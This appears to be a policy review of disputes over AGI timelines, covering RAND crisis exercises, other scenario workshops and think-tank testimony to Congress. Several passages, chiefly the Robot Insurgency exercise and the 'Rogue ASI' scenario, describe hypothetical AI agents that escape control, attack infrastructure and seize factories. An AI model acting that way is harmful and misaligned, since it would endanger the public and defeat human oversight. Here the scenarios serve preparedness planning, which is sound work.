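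So far the economic evidence favours the institutes that call AGI claims hype. In January 2025 Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) opened with that prediction at the end of the year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* reports that when the writer Derek Thompson examined the American economy in spring 2026, he found average growth, unemployment under 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In November, Lee Vinsel wrote in his newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026) that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

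However, *AI 2027* would also predict a roughly calm labour market at this stage, because its decisive advances happen inside one company. For AI to speed up AI research, only a few laboratories have to reorganise, not hospitals or law firms. Laboratories are also unusually keen to adopt AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) observed that the question of how to adapt had reached their own field first. He defended his framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. This states the framework's scope fairly, but it excludes the case that most worries people with short timelines.

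Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. Thompson accepts their account of jobs but disagrees with them about misuse. He thinks AI's unexpected new abilities justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that rivals can match the most advanced models within months, so restrictions would have to become harsher and would be harder to maintain. They argue that resilience would protect people wherever an attack came from.

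That reply creates a problem for their own advice, because if restrictions provide a delay of only a few months, hospitals and power companies may not have their defences ready in time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government is not known for this kind of work, though they see some value in short delays that give defenders time to prepare. *AI as Normal Technology* also explicitly excludes military AI from its analysis, so defence officials need other sources on that subject.

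### Who gains from the claim?

AI Now makes the commercial argument most forcefully. According to *The AGI Mythology*, AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that will solve everything takes priority over any present harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people were not going to solve climate change on their own. The promise keeps investors paying for data centres. It also gives governments an excuse to neglect the AI systems that already affect people while helping American companies win a race.

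The institute wants officials to shift their attention to those existing systems, and to give people with direct experience, such as nurses and parents, a real say in how institutions use them. The chapter is part of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a report about holding technology companies accountable to the public. Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, has since become less hopeful about advising governments. In *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, she says policy levers will not work "unless power is built from below".

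AI Now also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when fear of Japan and hope for new weapons led the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed to meet its own goals. The New Lines Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, has made the same comparison. It is a useful warning that officials can lose a great deal of money on a forecast about AI, but it is weak evidence about today's forecasts. The programme relied on expert systems, which follow explicit rules, and those failed for reasons that may not apply to systems that learn from data.

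Nothing in 2026 has made the companies' motives purer. But officials could easily draw too much from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years. A company would announce that AGI is near with 90 per cent probability if it really were, and with 80 per cent probability if it weren't, because the announcement attracts money either way. After hearing the announcement, the official should hold a probability of

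$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 22\%.$$

The official has learned almost nothing from the announcement, so the estimate should stay near 20 per cent. The commercial motive is no reason to lower it to 5 per cent.

Proponents reply that some of the people making these claims have little to gain. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools that could slow their own companies down. Sinha mentions an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned publicly and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". AI Now answers that warnings of catastrophe also advertise AI as powerful, and they may well do so. But if promises and warnings both count as marketing, nothing an insider says could count against the marketing theory, and officials would be discarding evidence from the people who see the newest models first.

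*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) makes a subtler version of the hype argument by comparing essays that Altman and Amodei published in late 2024. Both men say they are not prophets but still prophesy. They present AGI as the next step in history, admit to risks within a hopeful story, and make their companies seem indispensable without describing them as businesses. Barkett considers the fundraising-and-lobbying explanation "not wrong" but incomplete, because such essays also help to establish chief executives as the people entitled to say what the future holds. His comparison can't show whether the essays persuaded any officials, but it suggests that disclosing financial interests would not solve the problem, because the executives would keep their authority.

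Critics of AGI claims can also narrow the debate. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found that people who warn of extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and people who stress present harms all tend to treat AI's course as fixed. Some in the last group describe the harms as so entrenched that officials' efforts to govern AI look futile.

### What if the sceptics are wrong?

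By late 2026 the best-known sceptics no longer accepted the label. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the machine-learning conference in July. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani launched a research organisation called STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously, but still think human institutions will set the pace of change. They criticised both people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle.

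This shift was gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned, in the contents list of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that readers who warmed to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. But they had also written in June 2024 that scaling would run out and only the timing was in question, and they now put much more weight on the bottlenecks that come after a model is built. Other critics have gone the opposite way. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education given two weeks after STABL's launch, Watters (2026) rejected even the word "normal".

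Even if AGI arrived in 2028, most of what the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor recommended would still help, including technical expertise in government, incident reporting and defences against known risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply that argues their view of AI is deeply wrong, concedes that their policy conclusions may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more urgent.

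Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that some of their proposals, such as promoting competition through open model releases and dividing oversight among several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommended that governments go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. An open release is difficult to reverse, though, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A government that follows this part of their advice is relying on a long timeline, and it needs to watch for automated AI research as closely as any institute that expects AGI soon.

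## What happens in exercises that put officials through the arrival of AGI?

In a tabletop exercise about AGI, officials respond to an invented crisis without having to decide whether the AI companies or the sceptics are right. RAND runs a long series of these exercises called Day After AGI.

Researchers used this kind of exercise on other subjects before AGI. After using it to study nuclear proliferation, RAND researchers led senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through an invented crisis in information warfare. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, they wanted to help build a lasting national consensus on strategy. So researchers can use such an exercise both to learn how officials think about a problem and to get them thinking about one they have neglected.

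### Two hours as the President's advisers

A session lasts two hours and has ten to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure step by step. Each player speaks for an assigned post without imitating the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

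In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence and news reports about the crisis. Players ask questions, and the facilitator takes them through their objectives, the options their fictional staffs have prepared and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the committee must again recommend a course of action to the President. The players then review their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to ask what could have prevented the crisis.

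A notetaker records the discussion. RAND's analysts later compare the notes from several runs and list the judgments the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished the government had, and the "playbooks" (plans written in advance) they would have needed.

The crisis in Robot Insurgency is a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the sign of progress towards AGI is that AI agents can now carry out such an attack on their own. The designers set the events 12 to 18 months in the future and leave politics and foreign relations much as they are today. Players therefore plan as if the timeline were very short, though nobody asks them to believe that it is.

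Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, reported in October 2025 that his team had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios. The runs had taken more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out to about 13 people per run. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

### How much time is left?

Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the real dispute over timelines. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first learn that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company says represents AGI.

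Players had to judge China's timetable and the company's announcement without an independent way to check either. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, at home and abroad, and to have an agreed way of working with the companies. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American progress. They also saw opportunities to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Companies ask for similar help outside the game, as Anthropic did in its letter to the White House.

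Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues explain that some definitions require AI to match people at every intellectual task, while others stress how rapidly such a system could become superhuman. Suppose, for illustration, that normal consultation between government departments takes six months. Two officials could hear the same briefing, and even agree about everything the system can do today, but disagree about whether to consult. One who pictures AGI as a very able worker expects the company's product to take years to spread through the economy, and sees little harm in consulting. The other may picture a system about to improve itself beyond any rival's reach, and think the contest will be over in three months, before the consultation ends.

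The second official has a reason to bypass the normal process, and players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage wanted to do so. How large players thought the advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. They wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether such an advantage was real. This is harder than testing whether a model has passed a threshold, because whether the model's owner will stay ahead depends on what rivals do next, while an evaluator can run the model again.

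Players also disagreed about what to fear most. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about humanity's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. More information about the company's model might not have settled the disagreement, since two officials can agree on the date and definition of AGI and still rank the dangers differently.

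Predd and colleagues observed that definitions and recommendations went together, but this doesn't show which came first. A player who already wanted to get ahead of China might have chosen a definition that made speed urgent. RAND could find out by randomly assigning one definition to half the groups and the other definition to the rest, then comparing their advice. If the definition affects the advice, a company that announces AGI by its own definition can influence the government's sense of urgency before any official has examined the model.

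### Who attacked, and what to switch off

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who did it. The response they preferred depended on whom they suspected, and China's role in it changed completely.

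| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks fast, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who was behind the attack would be harmful. Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

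In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, are taking over factories, and don't communicate. Players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance and food, and a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks the government would need to respond.

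Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Players in two runs also raised concerns about the security and civil rights implications of fitting shutdown switches to large numbers of connected products.

In Smith and colleagues' exercise, players who blamed China for the cyberattack and players who blamed a machine wanted opposite things from Beijing. This is more informative than the finding the paper puts first, the need to identify the attacker, because the opening turn was designed around an unknown attacker and players could be expected to discuss who it was. An agency could use the result about Beijing today to work out which early measures against a cyberattack would still allow cooperation if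 its first guess about the attacker turned out to be wrong.

### A pandemic and an economic crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

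Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence work and closer monitoring of who was acquiring the technology. They disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changed the threat of biological weapons or only made existing threats worse. They also disagreed about whether the government should restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress it should give up for security. The first disagreement affects the second, because restricting models makes more sense if they give attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

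Disease surveillance would also detect a natural outbreak, so an official can support it without taking a position on AGI. Agreement on restricting models would have been more surprising, and better evidence of what the players thought about AI.

In November 2026, RAND published *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven et al., 2026), which covers a larger set of games about the economy. Players from government, business and civil society took part in 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. The report concludes that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets and that the wider disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

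The choice of scenarios probably contributed to the near-unanimity across 26 games, because one of the two is called Economic Crisis and people who spend two hours inside an economic crisis are likely to warn about one. The players were describing what would happen if AGI arrived, so the sceptics' evidence of a calm labour market in 2026 doesn't contradict them, and their warnings aren't evidence that AGI is more likely. The games are better evidence about how well institutions would cope. If people who know the safety net agree that it could not handle sudden mass unemployment, legislators have a reason to prepare the administration of job programmes early, as Sarma and colleagues had recommended.

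### What changes when AGI isn't in the script?

RAND has also used the format in Europe, with a less speculative premise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to launch large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' government had funded the company that made it.

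The ministers would have had to admit a failure of oversight and damage a national champion to act against the company. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model and depended on the developer's account of its risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Any influence the ministers had over the first company was now of little use.

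Officials in the FlowGPT exercise asked for much the same thing as the players in Two Moonshots, an independent ability to test AI, even though FlowGPT isn't AGI. The demand for government expertise therefore doesn't seem to depend on assuming that AGI is near. But RAND ran both exercises with the same method, and in both the government depends on a company for information, so the agreement could partly reflect how RAND writes its scenarios.

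The European officials also wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without such thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is practical evidence for the reassessment triggers that Sarma and colleagues had proposed.

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The workshop was closer to scenario planning, with participants considering five futures for 2030 rather than a single crisis. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes these futures.

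| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, short of AGI and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War at machine speed |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
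| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence that nobody controls | The end of humanity |

The Canadian workshop at least included a future in which progress stops, but three of its five futures contain superintelligence by 2030, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota called a stall unlikely. They chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, so the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't measure how likely each kind is. They described the fastest path for AI with a phrase from a company leader, Amodei's "country of geniuses" in a data centre.

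Cass-Beggs and da Mota concluded that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also listed recommendations that participants had raised. One of these, which goes much further than anything RAND reported from its exercises, would stop anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said what, so readers can't tell whether an intelligence official or an academic proposed this. The report also states that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone who took part, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the position of Canada's security services.

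### Games that try to learn about the future

Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to predict, and used their own exercises to help write *AI 2027*. Players' choices can suggest how a frightened government might behave, which could improve the later chapters of a scenario. But they can't show how fast AI research will go, and the forecast's date depends mainly on that.

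Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, has a longer record. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) collected facilitators' lessons from 43 games over four years, or almost 200 hours of play. They found that races were destabilising, that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with national ones, and that countries had to cooperate to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Many players in Two Moonshots chose investment and deregulation instead, though they had only two turns.

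That difference exposes a limit of RAND's format. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first can't change what happens in the second. A committee that votes to race China never sees how China reacts. A longer game can show the reaction, but someone has to decide it, either by writing the rules or by playing China. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising were reporting on a simulated world that some of them had helped to build, and players may have learned that races are dangerous because the game's rules made them so.

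Others have tried to make the opponent less predictable or the facts less clear. *Red Kraken* describes a cyber conflict exercise, with no AGI involved, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Members of two House committees played the American government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In *Responding to the Unknown*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed later by signs of foreign interference and the possible discovery of AGI. This uncertainty makes the exercise a useful complement to Robot Insurgency, where the players eventually receive confirmation, because real officials might have to act without it.

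### Who was in the room?

In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, though readers of an after-action report may assume that "participants" means officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run had 11 players, all of them officials, while the other three runs had six officials among 39 players. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior.

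The officials included former deputy secretaries, serving civil servants and military officers, and people from the intelligence community. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people recommended by invitees and its own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Officials who considered AGI a distraction were therefore less likely to be invited and had less reason to accept.

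Smith and colleagues defended the mix of participants. They wanted a broad range of experience because AGI could affect so many parts of government, and they thought a real crisis would involve both technical experts and generalists. That is a good reason to include analysts, but their answers aren't a guide to what officials would do. RAND could fix much of this problem by reporting analysts' and officials' recommendations separately.

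RAND's analysts also influence the results. Notetakers record the capabilities that players ask for and those that the discussion only implies, and RAND staff then decide which issues mattered most. Another team might produce a different list from the same conversation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and usually specify whether a point came up in one run, two or all four.

### What can four runs show?

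Suppose that a share $p$ of all the groups RAND might have invited would ask for a back channel to Beijing. If groups decide independently, the chance that all $n$ of the groups in an exercise do so is

$$p^n.$$

Even if only 47 per cent of possible groups would ask for it, all four groups in a sample would do so about 5 per cent of the time. Unanimity across four groups is therefore fairly good evidence that the idea has wide support, but poor evidence that nearly everyone would agree. With ten groups, as in Viral Uplift, the chance falls to about 0.05 per cent, so unanimous findings there would deserve more confidence. The evidence from both exercises is weaker than these figures suggest, because RAND did not choose the groups at random and made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs.

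A more basic problem is the lack of a comparison group. RAND would need to give similar players a similar crisis without AGI to learn whether AGI changes what officials want. It would also need other officials to discuss the same briefing in an ordinary meeting, to see whether role-play adds anything. Officials wanted to protect the power grid long before RAND's scenario had rogue agents attack it, so without these comparisons nobody can tell which requests came from the threat of AGI and which would come up in any meeting about a cyberattack.

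Because the exercise is set in the near future, players face an AI system much more capable than any that exists, with only today's defences. Smith and colleagues chose the date because AI was improving so quickly that a crisis in the short term seemed worth exploring. If such a system took ten years to arrive, the country would have ten years to improve its networks and learn from smaller incidents, so the gap players found between the threat and the defences is partly a result of the chosen date. Backup systems and quicker investigation of cyberattacks would still be worth having on a longer timeline. But players also wanted a psychological analysis of a rogue AI's intentions, which researchers could hardly produce now for a system that nobody has designed.

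RAND replies that it isn't trying to measure how common an opinion is. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when people don't yet understand how the parts of a problem fit together, because researchers can learn from the players' arguments which questions matter. They accept that AGI is hypothetical and its definition contested, and regard this uncertainty as the reason to run games. This is a good defence of the lists, because a sharp observation, such as the one about compromised communications, can be valuable even if it came from only one group.

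The same defence doesn't cover everything RAND has claimed for the series. Girven wrote that the sessions form "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI, and that they reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To show that change, the organisers would need to compare groups that faced different speeds and score their decisions, but Robot Insurgency has no correct answer to score them against.

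RAND's plans for future runs would help. Players might start with the ability to identify an attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, so that RAND could see whether they handle the crisis differently. RAND may also ask players to criticise playbooks it has written for them. If it assigned groups to the different versions at random, it would have the comparison that the early runs lacked.

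### Has an exercise changed a decision?

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a government decision to an AGI exercise. The exercise most likely to have influenced one is one the White House ran for itself. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, organised a planning exercise across government agencies from the Situation Room. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reported that it explored how an AI arms race with China might turn out and how the government would respond. The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI.

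Unlike a think tank, Sullivan had the authority to act on what he learned. The administration he served in placed tight controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. But the exercise's details and results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it led to the controls, strengthened an existing plan or made no difference.

According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Briefly's summary of the interview, Sullivan acknowledged that the exercise had not considered that a later government might roll back the controls. President Trump then reversed the policy. An exercise can test only the moves that its designers or players think of, and people inside a government may find it easier to imagine a war with China than to imagine their successors undoing their work.

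RAND could answer that it is too early to look for changed decisions. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for officials to deal with everything in advance. On this view, an exercise shows its value when something goes wrong and an official remembers what the committee lacked. That may be true, but then nobody could criticize any exercise until a disaster happened.

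Players asked for several things that agencies could produce now, including a plan for shutting down infected machines and a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first. Work on any of these would be an earlier sign, and RAND could check for it by asking former players after six months whether their agencies had started.

RAND could also ask players, before and after the session, when they expect AGI to arrive. The story is vivid but contains no new evidence about the date, so if players expected AGI much sooner afterward, the exercise would have changed their forecasts without giving them a reason to. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising planned separate work on how the game affects its players. At the end of each session, RAND already asks players to reconsider their first decisions, so adding the two questions would take about a minute.

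## What have think-tank witnesses told Congress about timelines?

Witnesses at congressional hearings speak on the record, unlike the players in RAND's private exercises, who don't have to defend a date for AGI. Each witness submits a written statement, summarises it aloud and takes questions, usually for five minutes per member. Since 2023, their answers about timing have ranged from "I do not know" to a second-hand estimate of one to three years.

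### Matheny's answer in 2023

On 8 March 2023, Jason Matheny, RAND's president, testified before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. His written statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), does not mention AGI. It recommends eight actions, including tracking where powerful computing hardware goes and spending more on defences against engineered pathogens.

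In the last question of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, asked the three witnesses what risks AGI posed and how likely it was in the near future. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said she never wanted to make a prediction on a congressional panel. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, said AGI did not keep him up at night. He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine-learning system, which could already happen. He thought more powerful systems would cause the same harms, so rules written for today's AI could adjust as the technology improved.

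His argument works well for unfair decisions about jobs, loans and prison sentences. It works less well for the dangers Matheny had described earlier in the hearing, such as AI that helps a government design new pathogens, because a more capable system might let people do things they could not do before.

Matheny, who answered last, said, "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question." He then listed steps that would be important whether AGI was nearer or further off than people thought: standards with outside audits, oversight of the supply chain for computing hardware, and more expertise among policymakers. He gave this advice three years before RAND published Sarma and colleagues' review of forecasting.

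Six weeks later he gave a Senate Armed Services subcommittee more specific proposals in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023). He wanted the Pentagon to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make companies report their largest AI projects. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for a computing cluster, $10^{27}$ bit operations for a training run and 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for a model. Officials could apply these thresholds without predicting anything. But they measure size, so a small, efficient model could become dangerous without anyone having to report it. At the same hearing, according to Defense Daily, Senator Mike Rounds asked about an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. Matheny replied that a verifiable international pause would be very difficult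 to broker.

Other think-tank witnesses that year also did not say when AGI might arrive. In September, RAND's Jeff Alstott built on Matheny's testimony with his own list of requests, the first of which concerned large computing clusters. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, told the House science committee that he lost sleep over people trusting machines when they shouldn't. In December, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, considered how a superintelligence might "hypothetically" threaten humanity in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

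Senators have also called witnesses with doubts about the technology or its speed. Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, records a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing held that September. The listed witnesses include LeCun, who doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, and Jeffrey Ding, whose research on the slow spread of innovations Narayanan and Kapoor use.

### What Toner reported from inside the companies

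Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, submitted written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. She had left OpenAI's board the previous November. Toner (2024) said that people in policy circles often treated AGI as "either a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers at the leading companies were entirely serious about building it. She said many of them thought they could do so within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three.

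These were other people's estimates. Toner, who was speaking for herself and not for CSET, said she did not know how long there was to prepare. She thought human-level AI within a decade or two was plausible enough to justify significant work now. She also told the senators that there was no high-quality, neutral way to settle the disagreement among experts.

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, used the figures in his opening statement, before Toner spoke. He mentioned 10 or 20 years and then called one to three years "the latest prediction" (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Toner had attributed the short range to some company staff and the long one to many, but someone listening to Blumenthal would have thought the short range had replaced the long one. A later TIME article quoted her testimony and called AGI "an impending reality", which is firmer than anything she had said about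 the date.

William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, testified alongside Toner. He thought AGI was plausible in as little as three years and, unlike her, gave a technical reason. OpenAI had just announced a model that, he said, went from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. Saunders had spent years training for the same competition as a teenager.

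Toner's recommendations did not depend on Saunders being right. She wanted Congress to require developers of high-stakes AI to disclose their testing and serious incidents, to support independent audits and to protect whistleblowers. She also wanted it to fund research on measuring AI, hire technical experts and settle who is liable for harm. She argued that these measures would help with existing AI too, and would let the government increase oversight quickly if the technology advanced quickly. Companies often said the science was too immature for regulation, and Toner answered that this had not stopped them from building and selling more powerful systems.

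### A million programmers

On 25 March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre testified about AGI to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, although the hearing was about military cyber operations. Only two senators attended, Rounds and Jacky Rosen, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Rosen, a former programmer, said AI could now supplement many of the skills people like her had brought to the job, but that she knew it "doesn't replace us."

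A few minutes later, Mitre asked what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. If the world has 30 million programmers, the top 1 per cent is 300,000 people, so the company would have gained the equivalent of more than three times that number. The fictional company in *AI 2027*, published about a week later, gains a similarly powerful workforce, equivalent to roughly 1.5 million engineers. Unlike Mitre, Kokotajlo and colleagues specified the month when this would happen.

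Mitre's question included no date, which gave the senators less to argue about. A senator who hears "AGI by 2027" can reject the year and ignore everything that follows. Mitre asked the senators to picture the day after the announcement. Someone in government would have to check the claim, decide whether the company could sell the model abroad and choose which networks to protect first. If no agency could do these things, the government would need to fix that whether the announcement was two years away or 15.

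The example also doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. A model that could only write excellent software could still upset the balance between cyberattack and defence. Because the story starts with a company's announcement, officials would have to respond before they knew whether the claim was true, as the players did in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise.

Mitre still implied a timeline by setting the announcement "in the next few years", but his written statement offers no forecast to support that phrase. He cited a single article in *The Atlantic* for his remark that AGI's pace was uncertain and hotly debated. He could have chosen a different contingency, such as a leading AI company running out of money in the next few years. The Pentagon should plan for that too, but it would have left the senators with a very different impression of where AI was heading.

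The company witnesses at this hearing were more practical than the think-tank witness, Mitre. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, wanted the Pentagon to aim for widespread use of AI within five years and to start with better data. His opening statement did not mention AGI. Mitre told the senators that the leading AI companies were "in hot pursuit" of AGI, but he was clearly not repeating what the vendors beside him had said.

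### Three witnesses, one hearing

On 25 June 2025, a think-tank president, an advocate and a company executive testified together before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The official transcript is *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Before they testified, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its machines as AGI that had escaped human control. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Peter Wildeford calls the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held.

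The executive was Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy. In his written statement, Clark (2025) defined "powerful AI" as a major advance beyond existing systems, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He told the committee that it "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He soon dropped the "could" and told Darin LaHood that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so". He told Seth Moulton they would arrive in "single-digit years", which could mean as many as nine, and told Jill Tokuda that Congress should be ready to discuss their effects on society in three or four years.

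Nobody asked Clark what his claim was based on. Ashley Hinson asked about conflicts of interest at Anthropic, but she was concerned about staff with past roles in the Biden administration and at the funder Open Philanthropy.

Mark Beall, testifying for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said "we don't know" when AGI might arrive, but pointed to a "San Francisco consensus" that it could come sooner than anyone was prepared for. He wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to test whether advanced AI might escape control or serve as a weapon, and he favoured a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He went further in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists and policymakers, where he put the remaining time at perhaps "three years—or 1,000 days", called for a "grand bargain" with Beijing and raised the possibility of nationalising AI development.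 He said the warnings came from "the very people who are building these systems".

Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank, declined to forecast. His first topic was the uncertain scope of the competition, and he told members it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop (Mahnken, 2025). He did not say that AGI was far off. One of his main fears was that China's leaders would expect too much of AI and start a war they could not win, which could happen whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

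Members responded to the warnings in different ways. Dusty Johnson said that what he had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. Ritchie Torres wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Nathaniel Moran asked where the United States should draw a red line. Beall said the danger would begin when an AI system could build its own successors, and Moran agreed.

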